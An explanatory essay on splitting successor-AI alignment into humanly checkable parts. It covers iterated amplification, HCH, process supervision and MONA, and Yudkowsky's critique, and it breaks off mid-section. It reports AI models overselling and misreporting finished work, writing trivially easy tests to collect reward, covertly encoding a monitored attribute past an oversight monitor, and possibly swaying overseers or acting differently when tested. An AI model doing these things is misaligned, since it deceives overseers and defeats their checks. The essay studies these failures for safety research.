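# Splitting the task of aligning a successor AI into parts that people can check

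## What it means to split "make the next system aligned" into checkable parts

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. AI companies already use each generation of AI to help build the next, and many researchers hope to hand over the alignment work too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the plan. Agent N and a team of human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1, a somewhat more capable system. If the evidence looks good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the team working on Agent N+2. The hope is that each step is small enough to manage, and that many such steps lead to systems far more capable than any person.

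Each round opens with an instruction to make Agent N+1, the successor, aligned. It is generous to assume that the AI receiving this instruction is capable and willing to help. Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But even a perfectly willing AI would run into trouble, because nobody can tell it what finishing the job would look like.

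### Why nobody can test the whole

In most trades, somebody can test whether the whole job is done, however it was done. A locksmith's customer, for example, can try the new key in the door. Such a test is called a top-level criterion. For a successor AI, Bowkis and colleagues rule out the obvious test, which is to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does any. They consider this unsafe because a failed test could be the disaster that the test was meant to guard against. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute, Griffin (2026) calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify". Griffin suspects that they could make alignment research harder to automate than research on making AI more capable, where a team can train a model, run a benchmark, change something and try again.

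Alignment researchers work with stand-ins, such as asking a model questions designed to catch dishonesty or running experiments on weaker and safer models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the stand-in that Anthropic relies on most, automated auditing. One AI agent sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model to misbehave, and a second AI grades the transcript. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but also the best alignment metric so far. A good score is evidence about the scenarios the auditing agent tried, but how far that evidence applies to other scenarios is a judgement that no score can settle.

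When people can't test the whole task, they can look for parts that they can test. Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose results together complete it, as a family moving house splits the job into packing, loading and driving. A local check is a person's judgement of one subtask or step, made without judging the whole. For example, a fact-checker might confirm a single date in a biography, or a researcher might read one transcript of an AI model under test and mark whether the model told the truth. Ought (2020), a non-profit research group, built an experiment from such checks. Each judge saw one step of an argument about a film review, and one step that looked unlikely to hold was enough to reject the whole claim.

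Some of the people who would hand this work to AI also picture dividing it by type of task. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, Leike imagined AI taking over one kind of task after another, rather than replacing one employee after another. He wanted 99% or 99.9% of the tasks automated, because the tasks left to people limit how much output can grow. If people keep one in every hundred similar-sized tasks, output can rise at most about a hundredfold.

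### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Whether a local check is useful depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum. At one end are crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Solving a Sudoku is an everyday example. In alignment research, proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks.

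A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Examples include choosing the better of two wedding speeches and deciding what a research paper implies about AI systems it doesn't cover. Even specialists can disagree sharply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a test of how well AI models judge research ideas, had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals for new safety experiments. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their differences in pairs, agreement was 49% across all 353 comparisons and 68% across the 65 in which they marked their judgements as strongly confident.

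A fuzzy task can be easy. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for what a bus looks like, yet almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to separate fuzzy tasks in general from the dangerous, hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement is systematically wrong rather than merely uncertain. For example, people tend to underestimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, so a second person's estimate is unlikely to correct the first. In alignment research, a hard-to-supervise task is deciding whether a large body of test results, taken together, is enough to trust the successor.

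An error that researchers share is harder to notice than a five-to-five split among ten of them, because it produces agreement, which looks like knowledge from the outside. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled. Experiment and, later, a better theory corrected that belief. A developer who deploys a misaligned successor because of a shared error may not get the chance to correct it.

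### An example tree

The root of the tree below is the instruction "make the successor aligned", which splits into six branches with two leaves each. No developer works from exactly this tree, and a real tree would have thousands of leaves.

| Branch | Leaf | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the wanted behaviour | Confirm that every written rule comes with a worked example | Crisp |
| | Decide what the successor should do when a user's request would hurt someone else's interests | Fuzzy |
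| Produce training data | Write a program that generates 10,000 practice conversations in the right format | Crisp |
| | Judge whether the conversations cover the situations that matter | Fuzzy |
| Train | Run the training job to completion on the agreed settings | Crisp |
| | Choose between a more helpful version and a more cautious one | Fuzzy |
| Test | Put a fixed set of questions to the successor and count the answers that match the key | Crisp |
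| | Read one transcript and say whether the successor lied or made a mistake | Fuzzy |
| Judge what the tests show | Recompute the statistics from the raw results | Crisp |
| | Say how much good behaviour under test reveals about behaviour in use | Fuzzy, hard to supervise |
| Combine the results into a verdict | Calculate the overall probability, given how the results depend on one another | Crisp |
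| | Work out how the results depend on one another | Fuzzy, hard to supervise |

Every branch of the plan pairs a subtask that is easy to check with one that is hard to check. The easy-to-check subtasks make the plan look promising, but their value depends on how well the hard-to-check ones are done. Ten thousand well-formatted conversations do little good if they miss the situations that matter, and a correct calculation from wrong assumptions gives a wrong verdict.

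AI already does much of the work in the middle of the tree. Leike reports that during 2025, Anthropic's model Claude came to write almost all of the alignment team's research code, run standard training and testing jobs mostly by itself, and do most of the transcript reading. Reading transcripts is a fuzzy task, so AI is already doing fuzzy work as well as crisp work.

That line is also less clear than a table makes it look. Bowkis and colleagues note that tasks that appear crisp involve many small judgement calls about which misbehaviour to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to present the result. In their example, an AI doing research writes a test for scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The code runs, so a reviewer who checks only for that will pass it. But the file name can reveal to the model that it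 is being tested, and the test may then show only how the model behaves under observation.

Further splitting doesn't always turn fuzzy leaves into crisp ones. For example, the leaf about what good behaviour under test reveals might include the subtask of deciding how relevant a particular experiment, on a small model that researchers deliberately made misaligned, is to the successor. Experts may still disagree on that judgement. Bowkis and colleagues still consider a split useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the task it came from. They regard it as an open question how far alignment research meets even this lower standard.

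### Doing the work, training the successor, checking the claim

People can use a tree like this for three different purposes, and they can easily mistake a result about one for a result about all three.

One use of the split is to carry out the work. Different AI instances or people each do one of the smallest parts, and someone assembles the results. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls this factored generation and gives the toy example of listing all the nouns in a sentence.

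Another approach is to check a finished claim, such as "the successor answers honestly". People divide up the evaluation but not the work itself. Ought calls this factored evaluation. In the toy example, the task becomes choosing whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question about nouns. Ought switched its experiments to this form in March 2019, partly because checking is often easier than doing. For example, almost anyone can check a completed Sudoku, even if they could never have solved it.

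The remaining job is to supply the training signal, meaning the scores or examples from which the successor learns. According to Ought, the two kinds of splitting also differ in the signal they supply. Dividing the work produces demonstrations of good behaviour, but a model that can't copy them exactly also needs a measure of how far off it is. Dividing the evaluation provides that measure, because a judgment about which of two answers is better can serve as a reward. Ought's later primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, adds that trainers can supervise each step of a model's reasoning or only its final results.

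Success at one job doesn't guarantee success at the others. A team that divides its work well has shown what it can do when everyone is trying to get the right answer. A check also has to catch claims that are wrong but look right. Using a check as a training signal is harder than using it once. Suppose reviewers catch 95 of every 100 flawed experiment reports, which would be a respectable record for a journal. If the same reviewers are used to train a model, the model is rewarded for the five flawed reports they miss, and repeated training pushes it towards flaws of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in any research optimised for human approval, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

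Some checks also work in only one direction. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for optimism about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. A LessWrong commenter objected that a person can usually verify an AI's claim that a paper lacks a specific important idea, but can't verify its claim that nothing is missing. A reply in the same thread compared this to asking an AI for a better model design, where developers also can't know what the AI failed to suggest. The comparison is fair up to a point, but missing a better design means losing some efficiency, while missing a flaw could make the verdict on the successor wrong.

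### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem through many small, mostly self-contained pieces of thinking, done by workers who see little of the whole. The hope for decomposition rests on the factored cognition hypothesis, which Ought stated as the claim that any cognitive task can be split into self-contained subtasks of about ten minutes each.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* web page illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get fifteen minutes each and return their answers immediately. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, the two layers contain 10,100 helpers. Together they do about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a full working year, though no one works for more than fifteen minutes.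 Iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems, builds on this picture.

So the obstacle is making each subproblem self-contained, not finding enough thinking time. Harth, who wrote a series of essays on LessWrong also called *Factored Cognition*, distinguishes a subproblem from a mere part of a large problem. Looking up a city's population is a subproblem of estimating how many piano tuners work there, because anyone can find the figure without knowing why it matters, and anyone can use it without knowing how it was found. The eleventh chapter of a novel is only a part, because whoever writes it has to know the first ten.

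Many leaves of the example tree are more like the chapter. Suppose a worker has ten minutes and one transcript in which the successor gives a false answer, and must decide whether it was a lie or a mistake. It would help to know what the successor said when asked the same thing elsewhere, whether its training rewarded confident guesses, and whether anything in the test revealed that it was a test. Somebody could put all of this in the worker's instructions, but they would have to know that it is relevant, which takes the wider view that the method was supposed to do without. If the instructions instead include everything that might be relevant, the worker can't finish reading them in ten minutes.

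Crisp leaves, such as writing a program that must pass given tests, mostly avoid this problem because the standard for success can be included with the task. Fuzzy leaves depend more on context from the rest of the tree, so the hypothesis is least secure where local checks are already weakest. Ought describes the subtasks as "mostly context-free", and the hypothesis depends heavily on how much context they still need.

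### Three positions and four questions

The most hopeful position is that local checks can keep each successive system aligned, provided that every step leaves people, with AI help, able to oversee the next one. The opposite view is that splitting a task into parts preserves neither alignment nor the ability to do hard thinking, because a system built from well-meaning parts can do things that none of the parts understands. Leike and Carlsmith hold different versions of a middle position, in which people hand over the measurable parts to AI first and use the extra research to make progress on the rest.

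What divides these positions is mostly a matter of four questions, all of which evidence can bear on:

- Does divided work keep its quality? Forty workers who each see one page may produce something worse than one person who reads all forty.
- Do step-by-step checks catch false claims, including claims that someone built to pass them?
- Do checked parts add up? Ten sound results can still support a wrong verdict on the successor if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption.
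- Do the hardest judgements get easier when people split them, or does each piece turn out to be as hard to judge as the original?

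## The case that local checks can carry alignment from one system to the next

Paul Christiano worked out the most detailed version of the hopeful position in the second half of the 2010s, partly while at OpenAI. It starts from a trade-off in how developers train AI. A model that learns by copying a person's decisions is unlikely to do anything that would alarm that person, but it also can't do much that the person couldn't. Trial and error, with rewards for good results, can produce a model far more capable than its trainers, but the model will pursue whatever the reward measures, and for most things people care about, the reward only approximates what they want. Christiano wanted a training method that kept the safety of copying but let the model become more capable than the people it learned from.

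Some tasks have no good training signal of either kind. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls them "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do them nor judge how well an AI does them. Its examples include setting economic policy and designing a city's transit system. Experience would eventually show which transit design was better, but each result takes about ten years. Deciding whether a successor AI is aligned is the same sort of task, except that waiting for the results may not be safe.

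### Iterated amplification, step by step

Christiano's method gives the person, H, many copies of the current model, A[n], as assistants. In the amplification step, H answers a question by asking each copy about some part of it. The group is slow and expensive to run, but it should give better answers than one copy could alone. In the distillation step, a new model, A[n+1], learns to give the group's answers directly. A[n+1] is fast, so H can work with many copies of it, and the cycle repeats.

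```
train A[0] to imitate H on short, simple questions
for n = 0, 1, 2, ...
    for each of many questions Q:
        H asks a copy of A[n] a subquestion of Q and reads its answer
        H repeats this several times, then writes an answer to Q
    train A[n+1] to give H's answer to each Q directly
```

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the choice between two transit designs. Suppose the designs are a tram line and a fleet of buses (the figures are invented). In the first cycle, H practises on narrower questions, such as what the tram would cost over thirty years. One copy of A[0] estimates £400 million for construction and another estimates £10 million a year for maintenance, so H calculates a total of £700 million. The same procedure gives £550 million for the buses. A[1] trains on thousands of questions like these and learns to produce the totals directly.

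In the second cycle, H asks which design is better. One copy of A[1] supplies the two totals. Another estimates that the tram would carry 60,000 passengers a day and the buses 45,000. A third, assigned to look for risks, reports that the tram route depends on an old bridge. H must decide whether 15,000 extra passengers a day are worth £150 million and a possible problem with the bridge. This is a value judgement, so no copy can look it up. A[2] trains on H's answers to many such questions, so as it learns to compare designs, it also learns how H weighs money against convenience.

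A[2]'s answer rests on two levels of delegation, but H handled only one level at a time. Christiano and colleagues point out that A[2] needn't follow either level when it answers. The split only generates training data, and the model may reach the same answers in a completely different way. This makes the model efficient, but it also means that H's checks on the pieces covered the training data and not the reasoning A[2] will use.

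### The induction

The argument that this is safe works like mathematical induction, which proves a statement for the first case and then shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Here the statement is that the system is what Christiano calls benign, meaning it isn't working towards anything its overseer would object to.

- Base case: A[0] is benign.
- Amplification: if A[n] is benign, then H working with copies of A[n] is benign too.
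- Distillation: if H working with copies of A[n] is benign, then A[n+1] is benign too.

If all three hold, then A[1] is benign, so A[2] is too, and so on for every later cycle. People don't need a top-level criterion that could establish from scratch whether A[30] is aligned, as long as they have good reason to believe that each cycle keeps the system benign. In each cycle, the overseer is H working with many copies of A[n], and together they should be more capable than the A[n+1] they are training.

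Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following:

1. A[0] is benign, and capable enough to be some help.
2. H with copies of A[n] does better than A[n] alone, at every level of capability. If there is a level where this stops, the loop stops there too.
3. Benign copies, put together, don't form a system that pursues something none of them intended.
4. A[n+1] keeps the important features of its overseer's behaviour, even on questions unlike those it trained on.
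5. Each cycle corrects small failures at least as fast as it adds new ones.
6. The training questions include the subquestions that H will need to ask, as well as the questions people care about for their own sake.
7. H is careful and has decent values, since the models will learn H's faults as well.
8. The procedure is cheap enough that developers don't abandon it for something faster and less safe.

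That is a lot to ask, but in 2017 Christiano put the chance as high as 50% that the basic strategy could eventually work for one broad class of AI systems that learn by trial and error.

H and the copies must outperform a single copy, but the margin can be small. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with jobs that don't divide into parallel parts.

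The premise that benign copies stay benign in combination is more contested, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, has attacked it hardest. Christiano defends it by arguing that misalignment comes from optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores well, when that search finds something people didn't want. If neither H nor the copies start such a search, nothing should push the group towards a bad goal. Christiano accepts that well-meaning copies could start one by mistake.

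To see how failures build up, suppose that each copy gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000, and that one harmful answer is enough to spoil H's conclusion. If H consults 100 copies, the chance of a spoiled conclusion is about 10%. If A[n+1] learns to fail at that rate, H's next 100 consultations will almost certainly include a harmful answer. One remedy is to ask three copies each subquestion and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the failure rate drops from one in 1,000 to about three in a million. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes they share.

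Christiano also has a more hopeful answer. An overseer will want to be able to correct its AI, so an AI that serves the overseer's present wishes should help people find its faults. On that view, a slightly flawed A[n] helps H make A[n+1] less flawed, and people only have to get close enough to alignment for the errors to shrink. The alternative is that errors accumulate, as when each new key is cut from the previous copy and looks fine next to it, until one fails to turn. Whether errors shrink or accumulate probably depends on their type. A model that overestimates the cost of trams may well help H discover this, but one that has learned to hide its mistakes won't.

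### Whether the process can start safely

Yudkowsky has also objected to the base case. To be useful, A[0] has to answer questions roughly as a thoughtful person would, but faithful imitation is hard. It is easier to build a Go program that beats a famous player of the past than one whose games a scholar would mistake for that player's. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, yet they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model that could faithfully imitate a person's thinking might therefore have to be more capable than the person. Training powerful enough to produce such a model might also give it goals of its own, in which case developers would need a safe and powerful AI before they could begin making one.

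Christiano replied that the first assistant doesn't have to be a faithful imitation. The loop can start from an AI weaker than a person, as long as its failures make it useless rather than dangerous. From then on, the gap between overseer and trainee stays small. In Christiano's example, people can have an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they try to build one with an IQ of 200. Standard training changes a model in many small increments, so its capability should rise gradually too. The task is to preserve alignment through each small increase, which should be easier than adding it to a system that is already extremely powerful.

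Christiano also challenged the critics to make a claim that people could test at the time, either that nobody could align the systems of the day or that those systems couldn't help with amplification. The second claim is hard to maintain now that AI writes almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team. It is less clear whether today's systems are aligned enough. The overselling models that Redwood Research describes are capable enough to be H's assistants but not reliably honest enough.

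The small gap also protects people less than it appears to, because most of the overseer's capability comes from the copies of A[n]. If A[n] is covertly working against H, then H is relying on a hundred untrustworthy assistants to check a slightly more capable system, and H alone may be far less capable than all of them. So the small gap helps only if the earlier steps produced an A[n] that H can trust.

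Developers would probably run the loop on one continually updated model, because training a long series of separate models is expensive. That model would help produce its own training signal. If it learned to sway H's judgement in its favour, training would reward it for doing so. H could sometimes work without help, or use an older version of the model as the assistant, but either precaution would lose some of the capability the loop was meant to add.

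### HCH, a person consulting copies of themselves

If distillation were perfect and the cycles never ended, H could consult a machine that answers exactly as H would if H could consult that same machine. This is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It extends Ought's thought experiment, in which copies delegate to copies, into an endless tree.

HCH is an idealized description of what amplification is meant to achieve, not a design for an AI system, and nobody could build it. It also separates doubts about whether such a tree of people would be wise and safe from doubts about whether training could produce anything close to it. In 2016, Christiano described HCH as the best available definition of what a person would conclude after much more thought, though one with plenty of problems. He also noticed a tension between safety and capability. If H is cautious about what the copies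 may do, the tree is more likely to reflect H's interests but will probably be able to do less.

The tree has two versions. In weak HCH, each copy answers one question and then disappears. In strong HCH, the copies can keep exchanging messages and share a memory. This makes subtasks that depend on context easier to handle, because a copy that needs to know more can ask. The copies can also run any computer program by passing messages, including one that none of them understands.

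On a more modest reading, each unit in the tree only has to be honest about the question in front of it, and doesn't need good values. The copy that estimates the tram's maintenance costs has to give its real estimate, but it needs no opinion about whether the city should favour commuters over taxpayers. Christiano and colleagues say that training directs each copy solely at the problem it receives, so H doesn't have to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. Good values matter when H decides how to combine the answers. Honesty on a narrow question is also easier to check than alignment. For example, anyone can look up what similar tram lines cost to maintain.

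But the questions won't all stay narrow, because Christiano and colleagues expect the copies to take over some of the combining as well. One copy will then have to decide whether 15,000 passengers a day are worth £150 million. An honest answer to that is still a value judgement, so honesty alone is no longer enough. Honest answers can also leave something out. In the tram example, H learned about the old bridge only by asking about risks. The estimates of cost and passenger numbers could both have been honest without mentioning it.

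### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five puzzles. One gives the model a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asks where a particular item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, H asks for its position after ten, then asks where an item in that position would be after ten more. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle. The other four are finding the shortest route through a network, tracing which cluster a point belongs to, working through a chain of definitions, and adding up the values that match a pattern.

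A short, hand-written program played H, so no person took part. A second model learned to imitate that program so that the researchers could run the program less often. The main model answered at random at first, then learned the questions that H could answer without help, which let it help H with slightly harder ones. Whenever its accuracy reached 85%, the researchers increased the size of the puzzles, from 8 at the start to 64 at the end.

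The model learned all five tasks. At worst it was modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 splits from the program playing H, because learning to divide these questions is much easier than learning to answer them. So at least in a simple setting, a model can learn correct answers that nobody supplied by building on its own answers to easier questions.

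Errors also built up mildly. On the shuffling puzzle, the group was slightly less accurate at each difficulty level than a single copy was one level below, because the group needed several correct subanswers to get one question right.

DeepMind's AlphaZero program, which learned Go and chess in a similar way, shows how much such a loop can improve a system. Its network suggested moves, a search used the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the main difference is that Go has an external objective. The rules decide who won, so a network that drifts towards bad moves starts losing. No such result would correct a loop drifting towards bad judgements about transit systems, or about a successor.

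The 2018 experiments couldn't show whether the method works on the tasks it was designed for. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems, since every puzzle came with a known way to split it. OpenAI said at the time that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype, and that using a real person would have introduced complications. The experiments were even less informative about alignment, because a small model that tracks shuffled items can make mistakes but has no hidden objective to protect, so it couldn't show whether distillation keeps a capable model benign.

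### Rewarding answers instead of copying them

Leike and others at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, a close relative of amplification, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, people rate an AI's work, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI trains to earn high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, AI systems from earlier rounds help people rate work that is too complicated for them to judge alone. If the work is a new transit plan, one system might check the cost figures while another looks for neighbourhoods that the plan neglects. A person then uses both reports to rate the plan.

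Here the new AI system is trained to find whatever earns a high rating, not to copy anyone, so it may find a better plan than H and the assistants could have written, or a plan that merely looks better to them. An imitator is likely to inherit its overseer's blind spots, while a system trained for high ratings has an incentive to exploit them. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would use a learned reward.

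A common safeguard is to penalise the learner for straying too far from a model that developers trust. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, found that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced learner when the trusted model is only a prediction of how a trusted person would behave, as it usually is. A predictor has to allow for some behaviour it has never seen, and a capable learner can exploit this. According to Cohen and colleagues, all the most advanced language models of the time relied on such a penalty.

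This makes the distillation step look like a weak point. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version of amplification in which H and the copies also inspect the new model at intervals during its training. That is better than trusting the training to work, but it depends on H and the copies being able to recognise a misaligned model.

### Supervising the process and not the outcome

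Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes a related argument about training in general. Developers can adjust a system according to how good its results are or whether each step it takes is right. People often rely on the second kind of judgement. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

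Ought's example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The review involves clarifying the question, searching for studies, discarding those that are irrelevant or badly designed, and summarising the rest. People can check each step without knowing whether the supplements will work.

Ought gives two reasons to supervise an AI's steps rather than its results. Supervising steps can work where results come too late or never, as with long-range forecasts, government policy and alignment research. It also gives the AI no measure of results to game. Both reasons apply to aligning a successor, but this approach, too, works only if factored cognition does.

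Ought also saw that a developer with a well-organised system of understandable parts can nearly always raise the system's score by training all the parts together on the final result. Each part then does whatever helps the total, so people can no longer judge it by its original job. Ought conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained on results had already replaced more structured ones.

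### What has become of process supervision

The early evidence was encouraging. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each reasoning step. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), they found that feedback on final answers alone was enough to make a model's answers accurate, but not enough to ensure that its reasoning was correct. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a reward model trained on feedback on every step was much more reliable than one trained on feedback on final answers, though OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

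Developers then moved away from rewarding individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a Chinese model that performed about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the model's first version, R1-Zero, learned from simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the learner finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that by July 2026 most reinforcement learning for reasoning relied solely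 on rewards for outcomes. It adds that feedback on steps can make training less stable and reasoning needlessly long.

This is a setback for process supervision, but not a direct test of Ought's argument. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, and Ought was mainly concerned with tasks where it can't. DeepSeek's difficulty in defining a correct step is more worrying, because steps in a forecast or a safety assessment are likely to be harder to judge than steps in a calculation. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, the reasoning became easier for people to follow, and so to check, but performance fell slightly.

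The idea has survived in a narrower form. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose training an AI agent to care only about its next step. An ordinary agent learns to take whatever action leads to the most reward over time, including through plans that no overseer understands. Their method replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

```
ordinary training:  maximise reward now + expected later rewards
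MONA:               maximise reward now + the overseer's estimate of how
                    useful this action will be later
```

The overseer gives that estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if each step looked sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. An agent trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, models judged loan applications while a monitor looked for any mention of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the nationality along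 in encoded form, and MONA didn't. MONA achieved both results without the overseer having to notice the cheating.

MONA can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. A good local check is therefore still necessary, and they recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge single steps.

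*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay that connects the older idea with MONA, raises a different problem. Approving each step doesn't reveal the thinking between steps. An AI might work privately for five hours and then propose one harmless-looking email, and the overseer would see only the email. The essay accepts that this kind of training avoids rewarding an AI for gaining power in the outside world. But the AI may still develop long-term goals of its own, because having them could help it predict what the overseer will approve.

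The method also makes systems less capable. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they considered the dangers of those systems limited. The essay's author expects the loss of capability to be small now but very large for AI powerful enough to transform the economy, which would struggle to learn from its own mistakes under this kind of training. Ought hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would persuade developers to switch for the most important uses, but if the essay's author is right, that is when switching would sacrifice the most capability.

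## The case that neither alignment nor hard thinking survives being split

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's plan, and the published version includes Christiano's replies among the objections. Yudkowsky admitted that he might have misunderstood the plan. It left many details open, and whenever Christiano settled one to meet an objection, another difficulty seemed to get worse. For example, the people in the tree could learn more if each worked for a month instead of a day, but then they would produce far too few training examples.

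John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticized the same family of plans in 2022. He mostly doubted that a system assembled from small pieces of thinking would think well, while Yudkowsky mostly doubted that it would be safe.

### Good people running a machine that nobody understands

The inductive argument for iterated amplification works only if a group of benign copies is itself benign. Yudkowsky's first objection is that aligned parts don't in general make an aligned whole, so the plan needs a further premise. He couldn't tell what Christiano's premise was.

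Yudkowsky compares this to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room with an enormous rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce sensible answers in Chinese. Searle argued that a computer following such rules wouldn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky instead concludes that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. He sees no more reason to expect the room to share the person's good intentions than their ignorance of Chinese. For example, if the conversation is about what to order for dinner, a person who hates fish can't keep it off the order because they don't know what is being discussed.

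Suppose thousands of kind, honest people operate a computer by hand, each writing one symbol at a time. Letting any of them write a different symbol if they think it's right doesn't help much. They still can't steer the result, because none of them knows which symbol would make it better.

Yudkowsky's more detailed example is Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks. Ordinary training uses the slope of the error to work out how to adjust each of the network's parameters. Hessian-free optimisation also uses the curvature, which is how the slope changes as the parameters change. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries, so the technique computes the required information without building the table.

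Yudkowsky asks whether a huge group of workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic, is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening, and is then replaced by a new one. He chose this technique because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. Anyone who has sat in a car can get some idea of a second derivative from the feeling of acceleration, but no similar experience would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design, let alone invent it.

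So no single worker can understand the invention. If the group produces it anyway, the workers must be carrying out a larger process that none of them understands, like the person in the room. They can't tell whether the invention is being put to good or bad use. In Yudkowsky's view, an agent's alignment applies to what it understands, and here no worker understands the important things.

Christiano replied that the argument rests on the copies never starting a search for something harmful, not on the claim that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". Christiano agreed that if the copies did start such a search, the plan would leave the original problem unsolved. The two therefore agree on the general rule but disagree about whether a group can become much more capable without such a search. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far people can divide thinking, and wanted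 to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two had different intuitions and running the experiments.

This supplies the missing premise, but local checks are badly suited to confirming it, because whether a group is carrying out a harmful search depends on the pattern of messages among thousands of workers. A person who checks one message sees an ordinary question and answer.

A group can also go wrong without any advanced mathematics. Suppose three workers clean up the successor's training conversations. One removes answers that are too long, another removes answers users disliked, and the third removes near-duplicates. If admissions of a mistake tend to be long, unpopular and much alike, the successor would be left with hardly any examples of them, even though a checker would approve each worker's choices.

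*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims that "alignment does not compose," so people have to establish it again at every level of organisation. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, gives an example. When several AI agents with fixed roles spoke in turn, changing their order greatly changed the group's results, although every agent had instructions to follow the same standards. Each agent reads what the earlier ones wrote, so an early opinion can influence everything that follows.

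Experiments like this support Yudkowsky less than they seem to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that the studies it reviews define alignment in different ways, and that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies can show only that roughly aligned agents combine badly. Yudkowsky's claim is a logical one, so a single example is enough to prove it, and the Chinese Room provides one. But that example shows only that a group of aligned parts can be misaligned, not how often this would happen in a tree that people had designed carefully.

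### A game without a final score

Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model for amplification. Yudkowsky credited its success to the final score, which amplification lacks.

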